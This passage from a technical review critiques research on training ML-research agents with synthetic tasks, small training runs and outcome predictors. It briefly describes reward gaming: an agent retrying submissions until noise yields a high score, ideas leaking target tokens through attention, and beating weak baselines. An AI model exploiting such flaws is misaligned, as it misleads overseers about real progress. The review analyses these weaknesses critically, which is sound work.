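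|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medals out of 22 | AIDE | 14B | 6 | 7 |
| Medals out of 22 | AIDE | 30B | 3 | 3 |
| Medals out of 22 | AIRA | 14B | 2 | 5 |
| Medals out of 22 | AIRA | 30B | 4 | 6 |
| MLE-Dojo score | AIDE | 14B | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| MLE-Dojo score | AIDE | 30B | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| MLE-Dojo score | MLE-Agent | 14B | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| MLE-Dojo score | MLE-Agent | 30B | 29.1 | 38.6 |

Zhou and colleagues write that the trained models beat the untrained ones in every combination, but the 30B model with AIDE won three medals both before and after training, with one fewer gold afterward. The 14B model with AIDE also gained almost nothing on MLE-Dojo.

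AIDE gave the smallest gains in both tests, possibly because it already selects which solutions to refine, so a model that has learned to organize its own trial and error has less to add. But AIRA also searches, and both models gained two or three medals with it.

The largest gain on MLE-Dojo, from 29.1 to 38.6, came partly from the 30B model making valid submissions more often, with the rate rising from 71.0% to 83.9%. If invalid submissions score zero, this accounts for more than half of the gain, and the average score of valid submissions rose from 41.0 to 46.0. On the same assumption, the average for the 14B model with MLE-Agent fell from 35.1 to 31.1, though this may be because the trained model made valid submissions on harder tasks.

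### Rewards from 25 test examples

The limit of 50 to 200 examples includes both training and test data. For tables, the instructions call for a test set about a fifth the size of the training set, so 150 examples become 125 for training and 25 for testing. If a classifier is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on 25 examples has a standard error of about nine percentage points. In the road task, silver requires a macro-F1 of 0.55 and gold requires 0.68, so a few lucky predictions could decide the medal.

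The prompt also includes a tool that scores the agent's submission and an instruction to keep refining and scoring until it is satisfied. If ten submissions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 14 points too high on average. Real submissions share many mistakes, which reduces this effect, but the agent can still earn reward by trying small changes until one scores well by chance.

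The prompt's example of a competition to score comes from MLE-bench Lite, so the agent apparently had the scoring tool in the real tests too, whereas the standard setup only checks a submission's format. The untrained model had the same tool, so this doesn't directly favor the trained one, but training may have taught a way of working that depends on the tool.

Noise in the test set was avoidable, because the script that generates the data could label 2,000 test examples as easily as 25, which would cut the standard error to one point. Predicting on a few thousand examples usually takes much less time than training.

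### What small tasks can't reward

A policy trained on tasks this small can learn to choose methods that do worse on large datasets. Suppose a simple method has an error rate of $0.20 + 1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples, and a more flexible one has $0.10 + 3/\sqrt{n}$. With 125 examples the simple method has the lower error, 0.29 against 0.37, but with 100,000 examples the flexible one does, 0.11 against 0.20. These formulas are invented, but the same problem would arise with any two methods whose error curves cross like this. The agent also has no reason to practise testing a script on a sample first, or keeping a large dataset from filling the memory.

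The 90-second limit adds to this. Trajectories that exceed it drop out of the update, so a slow method never earns a reward, however good it is, and becomes less probable as fast methods become more probable. Executions averaged 14 seconds, so the limit may seldom have mattered, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often attempts exceeded it. In the MLE-bench tests, each execution could take up to four hours, which gave the agent time for methods it couldn't practise in training.

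A generated rule may also be easier to find than a real pattern. An agent that thinks of measuring edges and contrast in the road images already has much of the formula, whereas nobody wrote a formula for which animals appear in photographs. The prompt asks for complex rules, which may instead be too hard to learn from 125 examples, and the scores would then mostly reflect luck. The policy could also learn what kinds of rules the generating model tends to write. The 64 validation tasks can't be used to detect this, since they come from the same generator.

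Zhou and colleagues measure only the combined effect of these distortions, and their results on real competitions suggest that training still helps overall. To find out how much the small datasets hurt performance, they would have had to train the same model on larger versions of the same tasks, or with a longer time limit.

### Cheap episodes with better credit

SandMLE lowers cost and delay but does little for credit assignment, because each trajectory still gets a single advantage. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with SandMLE, tries to improve credit assignment on 80 synthetic training tasks. Its agent has tools for inspecting data and checking experiments, such as one that reports whether features need rescaling. An inspection helps only if a later edit uses the result, so a reward at the end gives little information about whether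 the inspection was useful.

Their method, SPICE, gives each tool call its own reward. A frozen copy of the model calculates how probable the call was, first from the history alone and then with a summary of a correct solution added. The reward is proportional to

$$d = \frac{1}{|a|}\log\frac{q(a \mid h, c)}{q(a \mid h)}$$

averaged over several summaries. Here $a$ is the call, $|a|$ its length in tokens, $h$ the history, $c$ the summary and $q$ the frozen model. If the solution rescales the features, the summary should make a check of their scale more probable, and the check earns a positive reward. This requires no extra experiments, only more passes through the model and a supply of correct solutions.

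A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 48.0% of familiar kinds of task after training on final outcomes alone, and on 69.2% after training with SPICE. Success meant beating the starting script by more than 10% and by at least 0.01. When Yu and colleagues shuffled the SPICE rewards among calls of the same category within a task, the model still reached 59.2%, so about half of the gain didn't depend on rewarding the right call.

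Training with SPICE added 24.8 points over imitation alone on tasks that reused the training templates, but only 7 points on tasks with new data sources or prediction targets. The 7-point gain is uncertain because the second group had only ten tasks. Still, we would expect a gap this large if the policy had learned some habits specific to the templates. All the test tasks were also synthetic, and Yu and colleagues say that transfer to natural machine learning work is untested.

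### Training on real competitions after all

Other groups in 2026 used real data. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes 5,758 tasks, most of them built automatically from Kaggle competitions and datasets. A language model rejects tasks that a trivial rule can solve or that have too little data. SandMLE's final check doesn't test for either problem. Training raised the medal rate of a 30B Qwen3 model on MLE-bench Lite from 34.85% to 53.03%. Even before training, the model's rate was higher than the 27.3% that Zhou and colleagues reached with a similar model after training, so the agent program and evaluation conditions matter at least as much as the training. *BuggyMLE* (2026) makes tasks harder by adding bugs, and its agents work across a whole code repository.

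Zhou and colleagues call whole-trajectory training on real competitions infeasible. Du and colleagues ran it as a baseline, but the part of the system that updates the policy spent 87.6% of its time waiting for data. The medal rate was 62.1% before reinforcement learning and 56.1% after, though with a standard error of 5.5 points, the drop may be due to chance.

The paper's method updates the policy without waiting for the trajectory to end. It gives one reward to all the decisions between two successive experiment results, based on the medal level and on whether the score rose or fell. Waiting dropped to 39.3% of the time, and the medal rate rose to 72.7%. Like single-step training, the method penalizes a change that lowers the score now but leads to a higher one later.

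Reinforcement learning added about 2.3 medals out of 22 to Du and colleagues' fine-tuned model. SandMLE added one or two medals to the models first trained by imitation. The two papers used different models, agent programs and amounts of compute, so these similar gains don't show whether a model learns more per GPU-hour from many tiny tasks or from a few real ones.

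## Small language-model training runs as reward

SandMLE makes experiments need less compute by shrinking the dataset. When the research problem is how to train language models, the experimenter can instead shrink the model and hope that what helps a small model also helps a large one. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's research ideas with thousands of small training runs and used the results as rewards.

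### From an idea to a score

One model, the ideator, describes an idea in a few sentences. The rest is automatic:

1. A code-writing model reads the idea and the baseline code, and writes ten versions of the change in parallel. If a version doesn't fit the baseline code, the model sees the error and can revise it twice. The system keeps the first version that fits.
2. A scheduler finds free GPUs.
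3. A worker runs the experiment and uploads the score and logs. An idea whose code crashes gets a reward of zero.

The pre-training task starts from a slow version of the NanoGPT speedrun code, with the same 124-million-parameter model. Si and colleagues trained every model for 25 minutes and used $1/\text{loss}$ as the reward, rather than timing how long each run took to reach a target loss. Because all runs take the same time, faster ones can't fill the batch first, and the reward doesn't need a penalty for running time.

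The post-training task is to improve the GRPO algorithm for teaching maths to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward is the highest validation accuracy the model reaches within a fixed training time.

In early tests, some ideas changed the attention mechanism in a way that gave the small model access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues therefore froze the evaluation settings and had the model predict one token at a time in the final check.

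The model that proposes an idea gets a reward of zero if the code for it fails to run, even if the idea was good and another model wrote the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas.

### The price of an idea

Testing a pre-training idea takes 25 minutes on eight GPUs, or 3.3 GPU-hours, which costs about $23 at the H100 price used earlier. Testing a post-training idea uses one GPU, and the run script stops it after two hours, so it costs at most $14. These figures exclude the API calls used to write the code, at least ten per idea.

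For reinforcement learning, Si and colleagues used GRPO with groups of 128 pre-training ideas or 256 post-training ideas. Running a whole pre-training group at once takes 1,024 GPUs. The 68 updates of the pre-training run could then finish in as little as 28 hours, but would use up to 29,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000. The actual GPU-hours and cost are lower because some ideas crash early.

### Evolutionary search

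Si and colleagues first tried a search method that does not update the ideator's parameters. It starts with a batch of 50 or 80 new ideas. In half of the next round's prompts, the ideator is given earlier ideas that beat the baseline and told to propose variants that combine their strengths. In the other half, it is given a random sample of earlier ideas and told to propose something different. The share of prompts for variants grows in later rounds.

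Ten rounds on the pre-training task (800 ideas) cost about $18,000 in GPU time at the same price. Claude Opus 4.5 found the best recipe, which reached the speedrun's target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. The human record at the time was 2.1 minutes. On the post-training task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%, but the 0.6-point lead could be luck because 69.4% was the best of 500 noisy scores.

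Feedback from earlier results improved the search. With GPT-5 on the pre-training task, three rounds of search clearly beat the best of 240 independent ideas. But only Opus kept improving over all ten rounds, while GPT-5 and Sonnet levelled off early.

A language model sorted the pre-training ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that required new code:

| Model | Settings: average loss | Settings: best loss | New code: average loss | New code: best loss |
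|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

Ideas that needed new code did worse on average than changes of settings for all three models, but the best new-code ideas matched or beat the best change of settings. An algorithm that maximizes the average reward would therefore steer the ideator away from new code.

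### A higher average and no better best

The reinforcement learning policy was Qwen3-30B, which got the same prompt every time. On the pre-training task, its average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 updates. On the post-training task, it rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 updates. The best reward in each batch went up and down without improving.

Si and colleagues report the pre-training gain as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. These numbers are the reciprocals of the average rewards, which include a zero for every failed idea, so they aren't average losses. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline's loss of 3.255, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would explain the entire gain.

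The ideas also became more alike. At the start, 51 of 128 proposed one of two simple changes, either replacing one normalization layer with another or averaging the model's weights over recent training steps. By the end, 119 did. The ideator's reasoning got much shorter. In the first 20 updates, ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so GRPO reinforced short reasoning.

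The scale of the reward made this worse. A crash earns 0, the baseline earns 0.307, and the best idea from the evolutionary search would earn 0.318. Suppose 40 ideas in a group of 128 crash, 87 match the baseline and one matches that best idea. Their advantages are −1.48, 0.67 and 0.75, so GRPO reinforces the best idea only slightly more than each idea that matches the baseline. An ambitious idea that earns 0.318 when it runs has to run more than 96% of the time to match the average reward of a safe idea that always runs and earns 0.307.

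Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task: showing the ideator earlier results, rewarding longer output, and penalizing similarity to earlier ideas. The last two kept the reasoning long and the ideas varied, but none of the three clearly improved the reward, and the researchers stopped these runs early. Their experiments don't show that search is better than reinforcement learning in general, because search used much stronger models.

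*REI* (2026) reports a similar collapse for ideas about recommender systems. Training concentrated on changes to the loss function because they often improve the score at once, while modelling a user's several interests may improve it only after more work.

### Rewarding the best attempt

Suppose one policy always proposes an idea that scores 0.50. Another proposes ideas that score 0.70 one time in ten and otherwise crash, scoring 0. The first has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.07. But in 128 attempts, the second policy is almost certain to produce an idea that scores 0.70, so a researcher who needs one good method should prefer that policy.

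*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an objective that captures this preference, the expected best reward among $k$ attempts:

$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(r_1, \dots, r_k)\right]$$

At $k = 1$ this is the ordinary average. In the example, the risky policy becomes the better one at $k = 12$.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) explains that each attempt should get credit for the expected amount by which it beats the best of $k - 1$ others. With the rewards of 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80 from the pizza example and $k = 4$, only the last attempt gets any credit, and it gets 0.10. An earlier estimator didn't subtract the average from these credits, so the average advantage was never negative and the updates were noisier than necessary. The 2026 paper subtracts a baseline to fix this. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) shows that the objective amounts to a transformation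 of the rewards, so existing ways of reducing noise still work.

*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect more exploration. It proves that, on simple bowl-shaped problems, training on single attempts always narrows the range of actions the policy tries. Training on the best of several attempts can widen that range while the policy is still far from the optimum.

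TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, introduced, uses a smoother version. It trains a model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution. Its objective is

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

and, apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\text{mean}(e^{\beta r})} - 1$$

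When $\beta$ is small, this is almost the same as training on the average, but as $\beta$ grows, nearly all the weight shifts to the best attempt. For the four pizza rewards, $\beta = 10$ gives advantages of −0.71, −0.21, −0.21 and 1.14, while $\beta = 50$ gives −1.00, −0.97, −0.97 and 2.95. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no constant $\beta$ that worked well everywhere, because large values made early training unstable and small ones made the advantages vanish later, when improvements were tiny. They instead choose $\beta$ separately for each starting solution by limiting how far the update can move the policy.

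The method also starts most attempts from earlier solutions, much as AceGRPO does. It favors those that have led to the best single result, not the best average, and adds a bonus for ones it has rarely tried. An ablation on writing a fast GPU program separates the two changes. These are the running times of the best program in microseconds, with 25,600 attempts each:

| Training objective | With reuse of earlier solutions | Without reuse |
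|---|---|---|
| Favors the best attempts | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. The new objective helped a lot, but only with reuse. Si and colleagues' main runs started every idea from the same baseline, so a new objective alone might not have fixed them. However, these results cover only one problem, and each figure seems to come from a single run.

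Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that one run costs about $500, or two cents per attempt. The cost is this low because they chose problems with fast tests. At $23 each, 25,600 pre-training ideas would cost about $590,000.

Rewarding the best attempt also rewards luck, because among 128 equally good ideas, most of the credit goes to the one with the luckiest random seed. Repeating a training run takes as much compute as running it the first time, whereas a GPU program is easy to time again.

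Setting the reward threshold somewhat below the top scores may be a reasonable compromise. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compares rewards on three small tasks. Rewarding any score above the baseline closed an average of 21% of the gap between the baseline and the best human result. A graded reward, whose top level apparently required a score in the top 30% of a reference group, closed 103%. The graded reward also penalized poor attempts, so the higher threshold may not explain all of the difference.

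### What agents find in short runs

All of this assumes that a small run's score is worth maximizing. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their best ideas work for larger models or on other data. Some of those ideas include precise settings that a run a thousand times longer is unlikely to need. Opus's best recipe has a learning rate of 0.00168 and 173 warm-up steps, and Sonnet's changes several settings after 59.65% of training.

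*AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents that improved a small language model using 300-second training runs on one H100. The agents kept seven changes, some of which helped by fitting more training steps into the 300 seconds. Another widened the model from 50 to 94 million parameters, which also happened to correct a badly scaled learning rate, so the extra width was only part of the reason that change helped.

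In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents raised a 12-layer model's benchmark score from 0.162 to 0.224. They rewrote the attention code to run faster and used the time saved to train on more data. The step that added the data produced more than half of the gain. Faster code is a real improvement, but its benefit to a large model depends on how much of the training time goes to attention and how much more data would help.

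### Choosing training data with small models

The best direct tests of transfer concern training data. *DataDecide* (2025) pretrained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. It checked how often, across the 300 possible pairs of collections, the small models' results correctly predicted which collection was better for the 1-billion-parameter target model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that ranking the collections with the 4-million-parameter models takes about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute.

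Reliability varied with the benchmark. Results on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions, took much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. Results on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, were hard to predict at every size. A benchmark used to train an agent to choose data therefore needs to be predictable as well as important.

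*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used proxy models with 125 to 760 million parameters to select training data for a 760-million-parameter model. Proxies of every size led to much better selections than random choice. The benefit began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the target's, and the smallest proxy, at roughly 1/37 of the target's compute, lost some of it.

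Small models can also choose badly. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs. With ordinary learning rates, taking only the few datasets that small models ranked highest could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 above what the best dataset would have given. (Si and colleagues' entire search lowered the loss by 0.11, though on different data.)

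The remedy was to train the small models with a very low learning rate, which raised their rank correlation with the large models above 0.92 for all three architectures tested. If that is Spearman's correlation and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the small models put about 88% of dataset pairs in the same order as the large models. The low rate possibly helps because each dataset has its own best learning rate, so a test at one ordinary rate partly measures which dataset suits that rate. The shared settings in NAS-Bench-101 cause the same problem. The low rate probably makes the small models worse, but that doesn't matter when they are used only to rank datasets.

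### Do optimizer gains shrink with size?

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts each weight separately. Newer ones such as Muon and SOAP update a whole matrix of weights together. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. It measured speed by the number of training tokens needed to reach a given loss.

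Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers could be twice as fast as AdamW, or even faster. Wen and colleagues took a widely used AdamW setup for a 100-million-parameter model and made training up to twice as fast by tuning only the learning rate. Many of the claimed gains therefore came from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. An agent rewarded for beating a weak baseline could likewise earn reward without finding a better optimizer.

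Against a well-tuned AdamW, the matrix-based optimizers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Testing only on the smallest models would therefore lead to the right kind of optimizer but greatly overstate its benefit. It could also lead to the wrong choice among the matrix-based optimizers. Muon was best with ordinary amounts of training data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the usual recommendation.

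In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues argue that poor settings for the larger models cause the shrinkage. They worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with a model's width and depth, and reduced weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when the scaling was incorrect.

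Both results could be right, because Wen and colleagues measured 1.1 on models trained on eight times the usual amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues measured 1.4 on models trained on about the usual amount. But Wen and colleagues thoroughly tuned every optimizer only for models of up to 520 million parameters. They extrapolated the settings for 1.2 billion, and Qiu and colleagues expect such extrapolation to introduce errors.

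### Successive halving

Even small runs add up, and stopping the bad ones early saves compute. Successive halving, described in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), divides a budget equally among several rounds. After each round it drops the worse half of the candidates, so the rest can each train for twice as long in the next. Li and Talwalkar's random search used a variant that kept a quarter of the candidates each time.

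Here is a budget of 16 machine-hours for 16 training recipes. The last two columns give invented losses for a recipe that learns fast, $3.30 + 3/t$ after $t$ minutes, and one that learns slowly, $3.20 + 9/t$:

| Round | Recipes | Extra minutes each | Total minutes each | Fast recipe's loss | Slow recipe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 30 | 45 | 3.37 | 3.40 |
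| 3 | 4 | 60 | 105 | 3.33 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 120 | 225 | 3.31 | 3.24 |

Each round takes four machine-hours. Training all 16 recipes for 225 minutes would take 60, so halving saves almost three quarters of the computing.

The slow recipe is the best one from minute 60 onwards, but it is eliminated after 15 minutes if eight of the others learn like the fast recipe. A first round of 75 minutes would rank it correctly but take 20 machine-hours, more than the whole budget. If the reward for reinforcement learning depends on this elimination, the error does more harm than one bad choice, because the policy would learn to stop proposing recipes that start slowly.

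Comparing runs before their learning rates have fallen can also rank them wrongly, because Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls. Ying and colleagues avoided this problem in NAS-Bench-101 by training their short runs separately, each with its own complete schedule. Successive halving could do the same in each round, but it would then have to train the surviving recipes from scratch every time, which in the example raises the total from 16 machine-hours to 24.5. This makes the comparison within each round fairer, but the slow recipe is still dropped.

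### Which choices transfer

On this evidence, choosing between training datasets is the safest use of small runs, as long as the small models are trained with a low learning rate and their results on the benchmark predict those of large models. Choosing a broad type of optimizer is nearly as safe. Muon beat AdamW at every size in both optimizer studies, and developers have since used it to train trillion-parameter models.

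The size of an improvement transfers much less well to larger models. A reward proportional to the speedup at 130 million parameters may teach a policy to look for gains that mostly disappear at 1.2 billion. A reward for beating a well-tuned baseline at two sizes would be safer, and a gain that held steady or grew with model size would be more convincing than a large gain at one size.

Exact settings transfer worst. A learning rate tuned for a small model is often wrong for a large one, though Qiu and colleagues showed that a rule for how it changes with size can transfer. An agent whose reward comes from a single 25-minute run has no reason to look for such a rule. Rankings also depend on the length of training, so a method that ranks first at 20 tokens per parameter needs another test before anyone uses it at 160.

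The direct comparisons stop at about 1.4 billion parameters. Muon's later success is encouraging, but Muon is one method that people chose from many, and nobody has published a similar record of ideas that worked in small runs and then failed in large ones.

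## Predicting an experiment's result instead of running it

A small training run takes less time and compute than a large one, but it still has to be run. A language model can instead read a program and predict within seconds how well it will do. Unlike the surrogates for architecture search, it isn't limited to a fixed list of options. Its predictions are often wrong, so their value depends on what the agent does with them.

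### Which of two programs scores better

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested such predictions on programs for 26 MLE-bench tasks. AIDE and AutoMind, a similar agent, had written 1,329 programs that ran successfully. The researchers removed duplicates and limited how many programs could use the same method, which left 895. They then paired programs for the same task and dropped ambiguous pairs, ending up with 18,438 comparisons.

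For each pair, the predictor reads the task description, both programs and a report on the dataset. To make the report, GPT-5.1 writes a script that computes statistics about the data, a person checks that the script ran without errors, and GPT-5.1 turns the statistics into prose. For example, the report may include a warning that only 8.5% of examples are positive, so accuracy would be a poor metric. The predictor reasons in text, picks a winner and gives its confidence between 0 and 1.

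| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Guess | 50.0% |
| Pick the more complex program | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 61.5% |
| Run both and compare validation scores | 72.2% |

Even running both programs often gives the wrong answer, because validation scores don't always agree with the hidden test scores. DeepSeek's predictions therefore improve on guessing about half as much as real runs do.

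Adding the dataset report to the code and task description raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%. An irrelevant report gave 56.8%, so the gain came from the report's content.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly on the patent phrase matching task and 60.2% on the pizza task, but only 38.7% on the December 2021 tabular task. It did worse than guessing on seven of the 26 tasks, although some of those had very few pairs.

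### The cost of finding the better program

Suppose a run costs 1, a prediction costs 0.01, and running both programs always reveals the better one. An agent could choose between two programs in several ways:

| Strategy | Expected cost | Chance of choosing the better program |
|---|---|---|
| Run both | 2.00 | 100% |
| Run one at random | 1.00 | 50% |
| Run the predicted winner | 1.01 | 61.5% |
| Run both half the time, otherwise one at random | 1.50 | 75% |
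| Run both only when the predictor is unsure | 1.51 | 85% |

The last row assumes that the predictor is sure about half of the pairs and right about 70% of those. The predictor adds ten percentage points to the previous row's result and takes almost no extra compute.

Sometimes the agent can recognize the better program as soon as it runs, for instance because the other one would crash. It can then run the predicted winner first and the other only if the prediction was wrong. With accuracy $p$, the expected cost is

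$$0.01 + p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 2 = 2.01 - p$$

This is 1.40 at 61.5% accuracy and 1.11 at 90%, compared with 1.50 for trying the programs in random order.

A predictor is more useful when there are many candidates, because 100 predictions take as much compute as one run. If true and predicted quality are both roughly bell-shaped, picking the better program in 61.5% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between them. The program predicted to be the best of ten is then on average 0.54 standard deviations better than a random program, and making the ten predictions and running that program takes the compute of 1.10 runs. Running two random programs and keeping the one with the higher validation score takes 2 runs and gains only 0.36 standard deviations. Running all ten gains 0.99 but takes 10 runs. These compute figures exclude writing the programs.

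The calculation may overestimate how well a model can rank several programs at once. When Zheng and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rank five programs, it put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### Ten candidates, one run

Zheng and colleagues put the predictor into an agent called ForeAgent. AIDE writes one improved program and runs it, whereas ForeAgent writes ten, compares them in pairs and runs only the winner. The selection uses only comparisons that pass a confidence threshold of 0.7, which makes sense because the predictor was right more often when its confidence was higher.

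ForeAgent and AIDE each had 12 hours for each of five MLE-bench tasks, with three runs per task. ForeAgent beat 73.9% of human competitors on average and AIDE beat 69.5%. The reported 6% gain is relative, and the absolute difference is 4.4 percentage points.

About four fifths of the gain comes from one task, finding cacti in aerial photographs, where the share of leaderboard entries the program beat rose from 69.8% to 87.7%. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MLE-World* that 150 teams on that leaderboard tie with a perfect score of 1.0. A score of 0.99996 beats 87.7% of entries. The program's predictions therefore probably improved very little.

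The claimed sixfold speedup is in the time taken to reach peak performance, averaged over the tasks. It doesn't mean that ForeAgent used a sixth of the computing, since both agents had the same 12-hour budget.

When ForeAgent ran its top two candidates at each step, it beat 64.2% of competitors, fewer than AIDE did. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy validation scores. But with three runs on five tasks, both the drop and the original gain could be due to chance.

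*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) also uses language models to choose which candidates to run. On AIRS-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, this raised an agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the predictor run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Both versions took about 15 hours to match what the original agent achieved in 24.

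### Predicting everything a program prints

A preference between two programs doesn't show an agent how to fix either one. Ko and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-4B to predict a program's entire terminal output, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. The model, MLE-World, reads the code, a description of the data, the installed packages and the time limit. It first predicts the type of error, if any, and then writes the output.

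The training data came from running AIDE with five language models on 17 MLE-bench Lite tasks. Filtering left 497,056 programs, of which 41% ran without errors, 52% crashed and 7% timed out or were interrupted. Ko and colleagues kept the failures because an agent most needs predictions for faulty programs.

They tested MLE-World on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks:

| Correct predictions | MLE-World | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Copy the result of the most similar training program |
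|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal output | 77.9% | 41.1% | 28.0% |
| Error type, or no error | 86.4% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
| Validation score within 5% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 55.6% |

A predicted output counts as correct if it points to the same repair as the real output when the run crashes, or if its main result is within 15% of the real one when the run succeeds. Another language model judged the predictions, and it agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 120 test cases.

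The score predictions are less impressive than they look, because always predicting a typical score for the task, without reading the program, is right 55.2% of the time. The 5% margin is also wide. For a score of 0.66 on the pizza task, it is 0.033, larger than the gap between many competing programs.

MLE-World identified every syntax error, since these are visible in the code, but only 61.7% of timeouts and interruptions. Predicting a timeout requires estimating how fast the code will run, and each missed timeout wastes the program's entire time limit.

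### Running a program only when confidence is low

MLE-World's confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted error type, where "no error" counts as a type. If the confidence is above a threshold, the agent skips the run and uses the predicted output to plan its next step. The threshold is 0.50 for predicted successes and 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on the search method. It is higher for predicted failures because running them usually takes only seconds and returns the exact error.

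The agent skips any program that it predicts will time out. If it predicts that a program will beat the best score so far, it runs the program no matter how confident it is in that prediction. It chooses its final submission using validation scores from actual runs.

Predictions of error types, outputs and scores all become more accurate as confidence rises, but confidence that a program won't crash is a weak indicator of whether its predicted score is right. Among predicted successes, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 lowers the error rate only from 17.8% to 15.5%. At 0.50, the gate would skip 99.6% of these programs' running time, so nearly all their real runs come from the rule about new best scores.

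Ko and colleagues tried five ways of using the predictions to choose or improve programs, generally with four candidates per step. The table gives the ranges over these methods for 12-hour searches:

| Agent | Human competitors beaten | Hours running programs |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE alone | 45.4% | 9.9 |
| With MLE-World, no gate | 47.1–52.1% | 7.8–8.9 |
| With MLE-World and gate | 48.3–55.4% | 4.8–6.2 |

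The gate reduced execution time by 30% to 40%. The main reported gain of up to 22.1% is the relative difference between AIDE and the best method with the gate. That method repeatedly revises a program using the program's predicted output. The size of the gain is uncertain because AIDE's average alone has a standard error of 4.8 points.

A separate test suggests that most of the benefit comes from avoiding crashes. At each of 153 points from earlier searches, every selection rule chose from the same four candidates. A random choice beat 10.9% of competitors on average. A random choice among the candidates predicted to work beat 16.4%, and choosing the one with the highest predicted score raised this only to 17.1%. Running all four and choosing by their real validation scores raised it to 19.8%.

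Some of the gate's saving doesn't depend on confidence. In an eight-hour comparison, a gate that skipped optional runs at random did about as well as the confidence gate (47.4% against 47.2%), but it spent 5.5 hours running programs, compared with 4.5 for the confidence gate.

Collecting the training data took far more computing than training the model. Training took 43 hours on eight H200s, worth about $2,400 at the H100 price used earlier. AIDE's programs averaged 165 seconds in one evaluation. At that rate, the 757,186 runs collected before filtering would have taken about 35,000 machine-hours. The gated agents saved an average of 4.4 hours per search compared with AIDE, so it would take about 8,000 searches to save as much time as the data collection used. A laboratory that already has such logs from other work avoids most of this computing.

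### Predicting which research idea will work

Predictions can also come before anyone has written code. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for making a chatbot ignore its safety training, and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. (This is not the Wen who compared optimizers.) Both results in a pair come from the same paper, which keeps the test conditions comparable.

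A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of research ideas and given summaries of related papers correctly predicted which idea would perform better in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea with the pair shown in both orders. Guessing separately each time would score only 25%, so the model may have had some real knowledge before fine-tuning.

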